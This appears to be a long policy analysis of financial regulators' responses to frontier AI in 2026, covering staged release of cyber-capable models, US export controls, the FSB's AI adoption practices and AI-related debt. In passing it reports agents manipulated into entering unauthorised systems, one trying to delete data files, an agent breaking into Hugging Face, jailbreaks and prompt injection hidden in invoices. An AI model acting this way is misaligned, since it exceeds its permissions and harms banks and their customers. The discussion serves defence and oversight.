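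Small firms have a stronger case for relief, since a broker with 15 employees cannot run a security centre around the clock. FINRA replies that firms of any size can scale its practices to their needs, and the ESAs write that a "one-size-fits-all approach" would be neither proportionate nor efficient. That is reasonable on cost grounds, but cheaper attacks make small firms more worthwhile targets, so risk may be growing fastest at the firms supervisors ask the least of. Shared services could help. By November, Almazora reports, more than 1,300 firms had joined FINRA's centre for sharing threat information, and membership costs nothing extra.

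Access to AI is another obstacle. OSFI wants banks to use AI for defence, but Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. None of the Canadian banks that journalists asked would say whether it had the model, and euro-area banks appeared to be excluded, according to The Next Web. Other companies' models have since caught up with the original Mythos in many tests, so the restriction matters less than it did in April. A bank still has to find a model it is allowed to use, then decide how much access to give it to systems where a mistake could stop payments.

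Supervisors have kept their advice flexible, partly because of these differences between firms. OSFI, FINRA and the ESAs all ask for faster patching, but none sets a maximum number of days. A fixed deadline would push some banks to install untested patches. Without a deadline, a bank that has cut its patching time from 30 days to 20 can say it has followed the advice, even if attackers can exploit a flaw within one day.

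## Controls on the release of frontier models

Supervisors can press banks to patch faster, but the companies that build frontier models largely decide when banks will need to. Bailey therefore asked governments to act as well. He said "safe and responsible model release" should be a priority "on a global basis" and would benefit the whole economy, according to Euronews.

### Why a financial body asked for this

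When a developer releases a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities, other people pay much of the cost. Suppose a new model can find flaws in a database program that 1,000 banks use, and each bank spends $200,000 on emergency repairs. The banks pay $200 million in total, and the developer pays nothing. If the developer had waited a month so that the database's maker could fix the flaws first, the banks might have saved most of that money. Honest users would have gone without the model during that month, and the developer would have lost sales. But a developer that counts only its own costs will tend to release too early from the banks' point of view.

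PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* describes the letter as a call for financial regulators to move safety controls "upstream", from banks to developers. This description is right about the direction, but Bailey addressed the request to governments as a whole, not only to financial regulators.

"On a global basis" could mean that governments everywhere should apply similar safeguards, or that developers should make their models available to defenders everywhere. Bailey probably meant mainly the safeguards, since he complains that many jurisdictions have no protocols for developing, releasing and deploying these models. But he wrote after a summer of disputes over who could use Mythos, and Seers, reporting for Reuters, linked the letter to the US government's tight control of that model.

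The FSB's recommendations are not binding, and the ministries that could act on this one are usually those for technology, trade or security. In the United States, the Commerce Department restricted Mythos. The Federal Reserve, an FSB member, could not get the model for its own use. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate in July that "we are not the deciders as to who has access," according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

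The FSB's own work concerns the users of AI. Martin reports that it is examining how financial firms can safely use frontier models for defence, and Basar reports that safe adoption by the financial sector will stay on its agenda in 2027.

### What a release protocol can contain

A release protocol is a set of steps a developer follows before and after giving people access to a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed that developers assess a model's dangerous abilities, have outside experts check the work, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* offered the leading developers a "potential menu" of safety practices. Neither document had legal force.

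Testing before release covers both what a model can do and how easily users can *jailbreak* it, or get around its safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public model related to Mythos, in June 2026. Before the launch, the company, the US government, the UK's AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic thinks somebody eventually will. For banks, the main benefit of such testing is advance warning, which depends on testers being allowed to share their findings with supervisors. A supervisor who learns in March what a model will be able to do in April can tell banks to clear their backlog of patches.

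With staged access, a developer gives a small group access to a model first and adds others later. In the earlier patching example, a bank that took 30 days to install a patch was exposed for 10 days before AI, and for 29 days once attackers could build an exploit in one day. Suppose defenders get a new model 60 days before the public does. The software's maker publishes a patch on day 30, and the bank installs it by day 60. Attackers without the model still need 20 days to build their exploit, so the bank is again exposed for 10 days. If the defenders' head start were only 30 days, attackers could get the model on the day the patch was published, and the bank would get almost no benefit on this flaw.

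The choice of early users matters as much as the length of the head start. When Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, every bank that uses their software can install the patch, including banks that have never used the model. But such patches can't fix a program that a bank wrote for itself or a firewall that it set up badly. To find those mistakes, the bank needs access to a capable model or a contractor who has it.

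After release, a developer can monitor how customers use the model and cut off those who seem to be planning attacks. This could stop an attack on a bank before it succeeds, and the records could help investigators afterwards. Monitoring also creates a risk for banks that use the model for defence. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. A bank that asks such a model to search its code for weaknesses could therefore leave a list of them on the developer's computers.

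Incident reporting requires a developer to tell the authorities when something goes wrong, such as a model escaping from a test or criminals getting past the model's safeguards. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, a prompt technical report could have helped banks check whether the same method would work against them. Such a report is useful only if it reaches a bank's security staff within days and contains enough detail to act on.

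### How Anthropic released Mythos

Anthropic used several of these measures for Mythos Preview before any government required them. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. At the launch on 7 April, the company named eleven outside partners, including one bank, JPMorgan Chase. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, which often maintain software that banks depend on but don't pay for.

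Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Banks and authorities outside the programme soon began asking for it. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, argued that all institutions should have access, to keep competition fair and to reduce the risk of misuse. The body that runs India's national payment systems sought early access together with a few banks, according to Retail Banker International. British banks seemed closer to getting access. On 16 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected to give them access within days.

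In June, Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to more than 150 additional organisations in 15 countries. Euroclear, a Belgian company that settles securities trades for much of Europe, confirmed on 4 June that it was getting access, according to Nieuws.nl's *Euroclear krijgt toegang tot AI-model Mythos van Anthropic* (2026). Including Euroclear was sensible because many banks depend on it, and a flaw in its systems could hurt all of them.

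In the same month, Anthropic launched two newer models. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards sent questions about cybersecurity to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable 5 without some of those safeguards, and only approved organisations could use it.

### The restriction to US nationals

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an export control, and American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). The order therefore covered a German engineer at a New York bank and Anthropic's own foreign staff, as well as a bank in Frankfurt.

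The order's wording restricted Mythos to US nationals, as Reuters later reported, but in practice Americans lost access too. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Some early testers, including the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

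The government feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the only jailbreak it had seen evidence of consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration, the method found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and it said in its statement that the government's letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders had little to judge by. The example shows how hard it is to distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones, since a bank's security team and a criminal may type the same thing.

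The government eased its controls in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI, at the administration's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations.

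Eighteen days without a new model did little direct harm to banks outside the United States. The larger problem was that a foreign government could take away a security tool in one evening, without consulting the supervisors of the banks that used it. A bank that relied on such a tool to check every patch would have had to install patches more slowly or check them less. Supervisors who want banks to use AI for defence should probably ask what those banks would do if they lost access to the model.

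Some public authorities waited much longer than 18 days. The Fed was still asking for access to Mythos on 15 July, three months after helping to warn bank chiefs about the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that this followed negotiations between Brussels and the company. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months.

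On 6 October Anthropic replaced the invitation-only programme with three levels of access. Security teams, including those at banks, can now apply, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

### The rules in December 2026

In the United States, the federal rules are mostly voluntary on paper. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to their models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the order expressly disclaims any intent to create a licensing system. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, the director of the NSA decides which models the order covers, and developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) write that the order gave federal agencies until 1 August to design this framework. The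 order also calls for a clearinghouse where AI companies and agencies can share information about software vulnerabilities. The Treasury is among those agencies, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), so warnings from the clearinghouse have at least one route to banks.

The US administration used export law to stop a release ten days after signing an order that rejected licensing. The think tank Third Way argues that the government already has an effective veto over new models, and that Congress should replace it with mandatory, independent vetting that draws on classified information. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. A fixed process would also help banks, because they could plan around it.

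Some American states have binding laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report incidents and publish risk assessments, and both laws protect whistleblowers, according to Third Way. In California, developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, which is not a financial supervisor. Fifteen days is a long time for a bank if attackers can build an exploit in one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that modest state bills, which mirror what companies already do, have become law while stricter ones have failed.

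The EU has the broadest law of the four. Its AI Act requires developers to document their general-purpose models. If a model poses a "systemic risk", which means a risk to society at large and not specifically to the financial system, its developer must also assess the risks, protect the model against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. Developers do not need permission before release, but the European Commission can fine them and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act gives European banks no right to use a model that its developer withholds, so the EU had to negotiate over Mythos.

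Britain's AISI has some of the world's most experienced government testers, but they have relied on developers' cooperation, as in the tests of Fable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* recommends making AISI more independent of ministers. It also argues that regulating developers would let businesses that use their models worry less about safety. Bailey's reasoning is similar, although a bank would still have to check how it uses a model.

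Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering certain generative AI services to the public, so it comes closest of the four to requiring advance approval. But the rules mainly cover the content a chatbot produces, not its ability to hack, and they do not apply to services offered only to users abroad.

These differences support Bailey's complaint. Even the jurisdictions with the most developed rules mostly regulate documents, tests and reports. None of the laws above specifies which banks, payment systems or central banks should receive a dangerous model first, although that was the most important question for these institutions in 2026.

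### Does restricted access hurt defenders?

About 200 organisations had access to Mythos by June, while the United States alone has more than 4,000 insured banks. If criminals obtain a similar model, most banks will have to defend against it without having used one themselves. Large banks can hire experts to make up for this, but small ones often can't, so restricted access may put the weakest firms at the greatest disadvantage.

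Developers can reply that giving access to a few well-chosen users protects many others. Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first partners, and their patches reach nearly every bank. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI*, a republished CNBC account, therefore goes too far in suggesting that the Fed might be unable to start fixing its weaknesses without Mythos. The Fed could install other organisations' patches, repair faults it already knew about and use other companies' models. It still had a good case for access, because nobody else could search the code of its payment systems.

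General release on the first day would have been worse, because attackers would have had the model while almost all the flaws it had found were still unpatched. A better answer to Nagel is to widen access quickly once the main software makers have had a head start, with operators of payment and settlement systems among the next to get it. Anthropic moved roughly in this direction, though it took six months to go from invitations to open applications.

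### Models that anyone can download

Staged access works only while the developer controls the model. Developers of open-weight models give up that control when they publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, beat leading American models on some benchmarks. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, called this "concerning" and argued that the rest of the world would not follow American rules if the United States slowed down.

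In October, American and European regulators were asking banks about Chinese-built models, according to *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026). Financial supervisors can discourage banks from using such models, but criminals will use them anyway, and supervisors can do little about it.

Defenders of staged access reply that even a short delay is useful, because a fixed flaw stays fixed when the next model arrives. How useful it is depends on its length. AISI's comparisons suggest that open-weight models have recently been about four months (some 120 days) behind the frontier in cyber skills. If a software maker used all 135 days that Anthropic allows before publishing a flaw, and a bank then took 30 days to install the patch, the repair would take 165 days. An open-weight model could find the same flaw 45 days before the repair was complete.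 Most repairs should be faster, but a four-month lead leaves little room for delay.

Testing before release is the one control that suits open-weight models well, and it matters more for them than for other models because their developers cannot undo a release. A developer could test the model's hacking ability and, if it were dangerous, delay publishing the weights while software makers fixed the vulnerabilities the model had found. American and European regulators cannot make a Chinese company do this, but China's authorities could, and they have a reason to because Chinese banks also run Linux and other software that these models can attack. China belongs to both the G20 and the FSB, which is one reason it makes sense for Bailey to address a letter about AI companies to the G20.

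### National controls in a global financial system

Critics can also point to June as evidence that national controls make a global system less safe. A large bank may have its security team in London, its software engineers in India and its data centres in Virginia. If only American staff may use a tool, the bank has to divide the work by nationality or give up the tool. Its foreign offices may then be easier to attack, and an intruder who gets into one can often reach the rest of the network.

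Governments have fair reasons for some national control. They hold secret information about hostile states, and they might not want to give every foreign institution a model that could help someone attack their networks. A single world regulator is also very unlikely. But governments could share test results and agree in advance which foreign institutions would keep access during a dispute. The American and British governments both tested Fable, which suggests that sharing test results is practical, at least between close allies.

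The FSB could help with the list of institutions. Its annual list of the world's most systemically important banks would be a reasonable place to start, though it would need additions because it leaves out central banks and settlement companies such as Euroclear. According to the FSB's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), the organisation is also in contact with about 70 jurisdictions outside its membership, so it could pass on warnings to countries that have no AI testers of their own. The FSB wouldn't need any power over AI developers to do either job, but the developers and their governments would still have to agree to use the list.

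## The FSB's guidance for firms that use AI

The FSB can advise financial firms that use AI models, though it cannot tell developers which models to release. It published its advice, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in draft on 10 June, eleven weeks before the date on Bailey's August letter. It took comments until 22 July, published them on 6 August and released the final text on 15 October. Ho Hern Shin, deputy managing director of Singapore's central bank, led the work, according to the FSB's press release on the draft.

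The guidance is not binding, and the draft calls it a "menu" that sets no international standard. Small firms can adapt the practices or use only those that apply to them. The FSB still "strongly" encourages boards and senior managers to consult them. Among law firms' commentaries, Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that the practices will influence supervision, and Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* suggests that supervisors may use them as a yardstick. A bank that ignores the guidance breaks no rule, but its supervisor may ask why it has no list of its AI systems.

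### The twelve practices

The first four practices cover how to govern AI across the whole firm. The other eight cover how to manage particular uses of it, from the first idea until the firm switches the system off. Two of those eight, on security and suppliers, apply at every stage. The names below are from the final version, as listed in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

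| What it governs | Practice | What a firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| The whole firm | 1. Strategic direction and oversight | Fit AI to its strategy and limit the risks it accepts |
| | 2. Governance and accountability | Decide who is responsible for what |
| | 3. AI risk management | Add AI to existing risk controls and record each use |
| | 4. Organisational adaptability | Update skills and controls as AI changes |
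| Each use of AI | 5. Risk assessment | Judge how important and how risky the use is, before launch and afterwards |
| | 6. Technology selection | Choose a system that suits the task and its risks |
| | 7. Data governance | Keep data accurate, complete and secure |
| | 8. Explainability and transparency | Understand how the system produces its results, or add other controls |
| | 9. Performance management | Test the system and keep monitoring it |
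| | 10. Human oversight | Match supervision to the system's risk and autonomy |
| Security and suppliers | 11. Cyber and ICT security | Prepare for AI-related attacks and failures |
| | 12. Third-party risk management | Manage dependence on outside AI companies |

Most of this is ordinary risk management applied to a new technology. It becomes more demanding when the technology can act by itself.

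### A bank that lets an AI agent approve payments

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to take over from staff who approve 10,000 customer payments a day. The board first has to decide whether to allow this. The FSB suggests that boards might prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical areas. FINRA suggests keeping agents out of payment systems, so it would probably stop the project at this stage.

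If the board goes ahead, it might let the agent approve routine payments but never change a payee's account details. The bank then makes a manager in the payments department responsible for the agent. Its risk team and auditors each check the agent independently of the people who built it. The bank also records which tools the agent can use and what limits apply. Some banks in the FSB's case studies "certify" an agent for a defined set of tasks, so that other departments can reuse it within those limits. Staff need training to notice odd behaviour, and the bank should tighten its controls after a near miss rather than wait for a loss.

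The next step is the risk assessment, which separates *materiality*, how much the bank depends on a use of AI, from *risk*, how much harm that use could do. Approving payments scores high on both. An agent that only sorts invoices has low materiality, but if it has a login to the payment system, it could do as much damage as the agent that approves payments. A bank that assessed only materiality would miss this. The FSB also wants firms to repeat the assessment when circumstances change, for example when a trial on 100 payments a day grows to 10,000.

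The bank may find at the selection stage that it doesn't need an agent. Ordinary software with fixed rules might handle most payments, and its decisions would be easier to explain. If the bank does choose an agent, it has to make sure the payee records are accurate and log enough information to reconstruct why the agent approved a payment. The FSB suggests logging the model's written reasoning. This can help an investigator, but it is weaker evidence than a record of what the agent did, because a model's account of its reasoning can leave out what led to the result.

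Testing matters more for agents than for simpler systems because small errors add up. The FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. If a task takes 200 steps and each has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is

*1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%*

Many such errors would be harmless, but the bank cannot assume so without testing. A large life insurer found worse problems when it tested its agents. According to DIGIT, people could manipulate the agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

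Then the bank has to decide how closely people should supervise the agent. If staff spent three minutes on each payment, reviewing all 10,000 would take 500 hours a day, and the agent would save very little work. If they reviewed only payments above $50,000, and 2% of payments were that large, they would need ten hours a day. According to Freshfields, the draft describes six forms of oversight, ranging from a person approving every decision to a person having general command of the system, and includes a "kill switch" for stopping a system immediately.

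A bank can also use a second AI system to monitor the first. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes this as a response to the limits of human review. It helps only if the second system catches what the first one misses, and two agents built on the same model may well be fooled by the same invoice.

One of the FSB's case studies suggests a better division of labour. A large international bank uses an agent to look for new kinds of fraud and propose rules for catching them. Its fraud team approves every rule before it takes effect, and ordinary systems then apply the rules to millions of payments. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year. The FSB doesn't name the bank, so outsiders can't check how much of the fall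 was due to the agent. Still, a person can examine a few rules properly, which nobody can do with millions of payments.

The last two practices cover attackers and suppliers. A criminal might hide text in an invoice that instructs the agent to approve it (*prompt injection*), or slip false information into the records the agent consults, causing errors for weeks. The bank should include such attacks in its tests. It should also require its AI supplier to announce changes to the model. The FSB warns that suppliers may make changes without adequate notice, and earlier tests may then no longer apply. The bank also needs enough trained staff to approve urgent payments if the supplier's service fails.

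### What changed between June and October

The final text is stricter about agents. It says firms should have humans oversee agents more closely where the risk is higher and set "clear, risk-based triggers" for when an agent must ask for approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. DIGIT reports that the FSB also revised its advice on documentation, transparency and suppliers.

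The draft already suggested controls on AI agents, so the change is smaller than it may look. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the draft suggested audit trails, limited access to payment systems, and human approval, or approval by two people, above certain thresholds.

However, a trigger based on risk is more useful than one based only on the amount. In the example, a thief who wanted to steal $500,000 could split it into eleven payments of about $45,000, and staff would review none of them. The bank could catch this by also requiring approval when a payee is new, when its account details have changed, or when payments to it add up to more than $50,000 in a day. More triggers mean more reviews, so the bank would have to choose which risks justify the staff time.

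The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees". In the final version, it tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The FSB gave three reasons for strengthening the advice on agents: feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in using them, and their distinct risks and controls. The Express Tribune reports no separate reason for dropping the phrase. The FSB (2026) lists American, German and Spanish banking associations, the AI Standards Lab and a private individual among the respondents. EthicAI, a British company that assesses how organisations manage AI, praised the section on agents in its *Response to Consultation* and proposed six more risks, which helps to explain why the FSB wrote more about agents. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, supported the project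 but didn't want supervisors to turn the practices into prescriptive requirements, which was a reason to keep the advice flexible. GFMA also asked for more on firms other than banks.

The new wording suggests why the comparison with employees had to be dropped. It was useful up to a point, since an agent, like a new clerk, should have its own login, limited authority and a supervisor. But a clerk told to clear the payment queue by five o'clock already knows not to approve suspicious payments, while an agent given the same instruction might approve everything, because that clears the queue. The clerk also has a reason to be careful, since they could lose their job. A manager who thought of the agent as a colleague could easily rely on common sense and caution that it doesn't have.

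The OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, between the draft and the final text, and this may also have influenced the FSB. Reuters listed the break-in among the incidents that had worried policymakers, but the FSB did not give it as a reason.

### Bailey's October letter

Bailey's next letter to the G20 came out on 12 October, three days before the ministers and governors met in Bangkok. According to the FSB press release reproduced by Basar, Bailey highlighted volatile government bond markets, weaknesses in private credit and risks related to AI. He also introduced the finished practices and said the rapid pace of AI development would keep safe adoption on the FSB's agenda in 2027.

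By October, the Financial Stability Board had shifted its emphasis from the dangers of frontier AI to its own work in progress. Its August press release put frontier AI and cyber risk first, followed by Bailey's call for governments to support safe model release. The October release on the FSB's website is titled "FSB Chair sets out FSB work on AI and stablecoins". Its summary of the letter doesn't mention frontier models or cyberattacks, or repeat the call about model release.

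This is only weak evidence that Bailey had become less worried. The US presidency had requested reports on AI, the modernisation of financial regulation, the progress of earlier reforms and emergency funding for failing banks. The October letter accompanied those reports, so it naturally dealt with finished work. The request also shows that the United States wanted advice on how financial firms could adopt AI, even though it had left AI off its list of priorities for the finance track.

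### How far the guidance answers the August warning

In June the FSB said that it had not developed the practices to address risks from frontier models, the danger Bailey described in August, though some would help firms respond (Orrick, 2026). The draft nevertheless describes models that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by themselves, including previously unknown ones, and warns that they greatly shorten the time between discovery and attack.

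Most of the 12 practices would not apply to a bank that uses no AI, yet criminals with a frontier model could attack it as easily as any other bank. A bank that uses an AI agent for payments could supervise it perfectly and still lose its records because it took 30 days to patch a firewall.

Some of the practices do help against outside attackers. Under the cybersecurity practice, firms should include AI-related attacks in their exercises, share threat information and use AI for defence where appropriate. Under the adaptability practice, they should keep track of what new models can do. These measures support what Bailey asked firms to do in August, but the ECB's demand for funded plans with deadlines is much more likely to get a slow bank to act.

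The guidance covers only part of the problem with AI suppliers. A bank can check its own supplier, negotiate better terms and plan for an outage, but it can do little about the financial system's dependence on a few companies, which the FSB acknowledges in the draft. Addressing that dependence is the job of the authorities that oversee critical third parties.

The guidance is least useful for influencing developers. A large bank might use its contract to demand warning of changes to a model, but no bank can stop a developer from selling the same model to someone else or publishing its weights. The practices also don't deal with high share prices or leverage, the other half of Bailey's warning. The closest they come to it is a passage on firms that use similar models and may therefore all sell at the same time.

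Wider adoption could even add to the cyber risk. Every agent with access to a payment system gives attackers another target, and often makes the bank depend on another supplier. The FSB answers that avoiding AI has risks too, because a bank without it may be worse at detecting fraud. That is a good argument for the agent that proposes fraud rules, but a weaker one for an agent that approves payments, where the main benefit is lower staff costs and a mistake can send customers' money to a thief.

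The FSB has said little about separate work on frontier AI beyond the review of its options that it mentioned in August. None of the reports listed with the October letter covers attackers' use of AI or the release of models. DIGIT reports that the FSB plans to update the practices as the technology changes, so a later version could include advice on faster patching or on exercises that simulate several banks losing the same supplier.

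## AI share valuations and the debt behind AI investment

Bailey also warned about "stretched" AI valuations and cross-investment between AI companies and hyperscalers. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve, the ECB and the Bank of England all published figures that help test this warning.

### What "stretched" means

A share price is stretched when investors pay much more for a company's profits than they have paid for similar profits in the past. A stretched price may be justified if investors have good reasons to expect unusual growth.

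The most common measure is the *price-earnings ratio*, the price of a share divided by a year's profit per share. The forward ratio uses the profit analysts expect over the next year, so a $100 share with an expected profit of $5 has a forward ratio of 20. For the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, the forward ratio was 17.7 on 5 November 2026, the lowest in three years, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). The average was 19.8 over five years, 19.1 over ten and 17.6 over fifteen, so by recent standards American shares did not look expensive.

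In December 2025 the Bank of England warned that US share valuations were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet shares that collapsed in 2000, as Newswav's *US tech valuations close to most stretched since dot-com bubble, Bank warns* (2025) reported. Between the start of 2026 and 21 October, the S&P 500 rose by 13.3% but its companies' expected profits rose by 31%, so the ratio of share prices to expected profits fell by 13.5%, according to Yardeni Research figures in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026).

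The Fed still considered shares expensive in its Financial Stability Report of 13 November. The forward ratio had fallen over the year but was above its historical median, according to 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a summary of the report by the Chinese outlet Yicai. The Fed was probably comparing the ratio with those of a longer period, including years when investors paid much less for each dollar of profit.

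Shares also look more expensive compared with bonds. The *equity premium* is the extra return that investors expect for holding shares instead of safe government debt. A rough estimate is the expected yearly profit as a percentage of the share price, minus the bond yield. At a price-earnings ratio of 17.7, the expected profit on $100 of shares is $5.65 a year, or 5.65%. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 4.71% on 18 August, so the gap was less than one percentage point. For most of the 2010s those bonds yielded less than 3%, so the same ratio would have given a gap of more than 2.6 points. This method underestimates the premium because profits tend to rise with inflation, while the interest on an ordinary bond is fixed. But the Fed's measure of the premium is also near the bottom of its historical range.

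Central banks also watch how much of an index's value comes from its largest companies. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the five largest companies made up close to 30% of the S&P 500, the highest share in 50 years. If those five lost a third of their value and every other share stayed the same, the index would fall by about 10%. Anyone whose pension is in a fund that tracks the index owns shares in all five, so many people would lose money if investors were wrong about these few companies, though concentration alone doesn't show that prices are too high.

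### Why prices that rest on distant growth are fragile

A simple formula relates the price of a share to its expected growth:

*price = payout / (required return − growth)*

The payout is what shareholders will receive next year, and the required return is the annual return investors demand for owning the share. The formula adds up all future payouts, giving less weight to later ones.

Suppose investors require an 8% return and expect payouts to grow by 5% a year. The share is worth 1 / 0.03, or about 33 times next year's payout. If they cut their growth forecast to 4%, the share is worth 25 times the payout, a quarter less, even if the company has had an excellent year. The same one-point cut matters less for a slow-growing company. If investors lower their forecast from 1% to zero, the price falls by an eighth, from 14.3 times the payout to 12.5 times.

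The fast-growing company is more sensitive because most of its value comes from payouts far in the future. At 5% growth, payouts more than ten years away make up about 75% of the price, compared with 46% for a company that doesn't grow. Nobody knows which AI companies will be ahead in ten years, so investors can quickly change their minds about this part of the price.

Higher interest rates have a similar effect. If the required return rises from 8% to 9% while expected growth stays at 5%, the price again falls from 33 times the payout to 25. The rise in bond yields since the war began has therefore been a particular threat to AI shares. The formula is useful for showing how far a small disappointment could move the price, but it is a poor guide to what Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, is worth, because no company grows at one steady rate for ever. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review*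 (2026) warns that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI-related firms.

### How companies pay for AI data centres

In its December 2025 report, the Bank of England estimated that building AI infrastructure would cost about $5 trillion over five years, and expected about half of this to come from outside the companies doing the building. Until recently, hyperscalers paid for most of their data centres with profits from cloud services, advertising and software. If a project funded this way fails, shareholders lose money but the company has no lender to repay. The Fed found that strong cash flows had limited hyperscalers' need to borrow until 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

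Hyperscalers now borrow far more than they used to. They sold $121 billion of bonds in 2025, according to *Warsh says AI's hyperscalers are part of why your borrowing costs are rising* (Roytburg, 2026). The Bank of England expects them to sell more than $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Dow Jones, 2026). Together with chip makers and data-centre operators, they are borrowing more than the British government. The Bank expects their funding needs to grow again in 2027.

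The Fed counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such borrowing now makes up about 31% of new bonds from highly rated companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023. This is much higher than the Bank of England's 8% because the Fed uses a wider definition that includes other kinds of borrower, and compares their debt with a smaller market.

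Companies can also get a data centre without putting most of the debt on their own books. In October 2025 Meta announced an arrangement of this kind for Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana with a budget of about $27 billion. Funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm active in private credit, took 80% of a joint venture, and Meta kept 20%. Outside investors provide most of the money, and the venture owns the buildings and rents them to Meta for an initial four years, with options to extend. Meta also guaranteed part of the campus's value, so it must pay the venture if it leaves early and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount. The investors are therefore relying largely on Meta's ability to pay.

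To work out what Meta owes, an outsider must therefore look at its leases and guarantees as well as its debt. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It argues that the rapid growth of this financing is linking more parts of the financial system, which makes trouble in one part more likely to spread to another.

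### What the trillions include

Several very large totals for AI debt circulated in November. They measure different things and overlap, so adding them would count some debts twice.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Bonds that hyperscalers will sell in 2026 | Over $305 billion |
| Federal Reserve | New debt for advanced computing in 2026, up to October | Over $680 billion |
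| Federal Reserve | Debt on the books of seven technology companies, mid-2026 | Over $800 billion |
| Federal Reserve | The largest US banks' exposure to companies involved in AI financing | Nearly $1 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | Seven technology companies' future leases, contracts and guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers' debt plus their leases, contracts and guarantees | Just over $4 trillion |

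The Fed's figures for debt and other commitments add up to about $3.8 trillion, close to the Bank of England's total, though the two do not cover exactly the same companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the Bank counts Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the other commitments have been growing faster than the debt.

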